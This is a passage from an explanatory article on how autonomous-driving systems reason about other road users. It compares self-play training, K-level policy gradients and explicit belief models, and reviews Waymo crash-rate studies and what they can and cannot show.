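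- 2.1 per cent of scenes for self-play alone
- 1.6 per cent for a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving
- 0.7 per cent for self-play with the 30 minutes of human data

Training took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. The human data helped the policy fit in with people but did not change the share of scenes it completed without a collision or leaving the road. These human drivers were also replays, so the test shows that the policy keeps out of people's way, but not that people would understand what it was doing.

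*SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same weakness by tying self-play to a large model of human driving. *SHRED* (2026) widens the method by training cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own rewards and way of moving, instead of treating them all as variations on one vehicle. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to driving from camera images. It finds that performance keeps rising with more simulated experience, and that the skills carry over to real images after light adaptation.

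### Recursion that ends with training

Recursion can also shape how a policy learns and then disappear. In ordinary multi-agent training, every agent adjusts to what the others were doing before the update. They all change at once, so each one has adapted to behaviour that no longer exists. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent respond to the others' updated policies instead, and repeat this K times:

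θᵢ at level k = θᵢ + η × (the gradient of agent i's reward, given the others' parameters at level k−1)

θᵢ is the parameters of agent i's policy before the update, and η is the learning rate. Every level starts from the same θᵢ, so K levels still produce a single step, but in a better direction. In the paper's illustration, two agents are trying to meet. Under the ordinary update, each heads for where the other was going. With more levels, they converge on walking straight towards each other.

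These levels converge if the steps are small enough. Reddi and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the change from one level to the next is multiplied each time by η × L × (n − 1), where η is the step size, L measures how strongly one agent's gradient depends on the others' policies, and n is the number of agents. If η × L is 0.1, this factor is 0.2 for three cars but 1 for eleven, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. Busier junctions would need smaller steps. Under further conditions, the method converges to a local Nash equilibrium.

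Their method outperformed existing algorithms in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated robots whose parts learn to move together. Neither test involves driving, and the agents train together, so the results provide little evidence of how such a policy would cope with unfamiliar agents. NestRL also uses its reasoning levels only during training, but it was tested with unfamiliar human partners, although in a kitchen task rather than driving.

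### Cost, checking and rare situations

| Approach | Computing while driving | What an engineer can check | What limits it in rare situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested belief inference, as in the CARLO experiment | Multiplies with each level | Each hypothesis about what a driver wants and believes | Whether the networks propose the right hypothesis, and whether people act like the model's planner |
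| Level-k inside a network (ReWAM) | Another pass through both branches for each level | The paths predicted for other cars at each level | Whether the recordings contain similar cases |
| Self-play (Gigaflow) | One pass through a small network | How the policy behaves in staged tests | Whether the simulator produces similar cases |
| K-level policy gradients | No more than other learned policies | How the policy behaves in staged tests | Untested on roads |

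Self-play has the advantage in computation. Gigaflow's network made 7.4 million decisions a second on its eight GPUs during training. Explicit reasoning in words is far slower. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider it an unresolved problem that language models deliberate slowly while control decisions must be made in milliseconds.

Self-play policies are harder to interpret than explicit models, though an engineer can still probe them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed one road user at a time from the policy's input to see which ones affected its decision. Sisask and colleagues hid the yield lines from their policy and found that it had been ignoring them. Such experiments test only what somebody has thought to check, whereas an explicit model's assumptions about other drivers are written out even if nobody suspects them.

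The main disagreement is over rare situations. Defenders of self-play can argue that a policy will learn any fact about other drivers that affects its reward, including whether they have noticed its car. A simulator can also produce millions of dangerous encounters, which are rare in recordings. Gigaflow discards up to 80 per cent of its routine experience to concentrate training on situations the policy can still learn from.

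The argument works only if drivers in the simulator make the right kind of mistake and the policy's inputs include its cause. Gigaflow gives drivers incomplete views of each other, so its policy has presumably encountered cars that didn't react, and can learn to be careful around cars in general. But its inputs are road edges, lanes, stop lines, traffic lights and other road users, not buildings or walls, and it has no memory of where Red was two seconds ago. When Red is 20 metres away and moving at 8 metres per second, the policy gets the same inputs whether or not a wall hid Green for the whole approach, so it has to treat both cases alike.

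Adding walls and memory might fix this, and Sisask and colleagues say they must add hidden objects to their simulation before their policy can drive on real streets. Explicit models can be wrong about Red too. Jha and colleagues' model would be, because it assumes that drivers notice everything in plain view. The test suggested earlier for human drivers, staging the same encounter with and without a wall, would also show whether either kind of system takes the wall into account.

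### Crash rates on real streets

Driverless taxis already share intersections with human drivers, and their crash record is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes with a reported injury, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

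Later figures for all types of crash are also favourable. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 count, which covers 271 million miles. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, published *Rise of the machines*, in which Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Teoh and colleagues judged from descriptions of Waymo's crashes which ones a reasonable person would have reported, so the percentages depend on those judgements.

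None of this shows how the cars reason. The largest category in Choi's intersection figures was drivers who didn't look or didn't see, and a car with sensors on every side that never gets distracted could avoid most of those crashes without modelling what other drivers think. Caution would also help. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often. The 91 per cent reduction mostly reflects the car's own attention. Being hit from behind depends more on other drivers, but smooth, predictable braking could explain that reduction as easily as a forecast of what the driver behind expects.

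To measure what nested reasoning contributes, a company would have to run two versions of its software on the same streets, one with it and one without. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles from the institute's study. At that rate, if nested reasoning prevented one crash in ten, each version would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is more than four times the distance in Waymo's September count.
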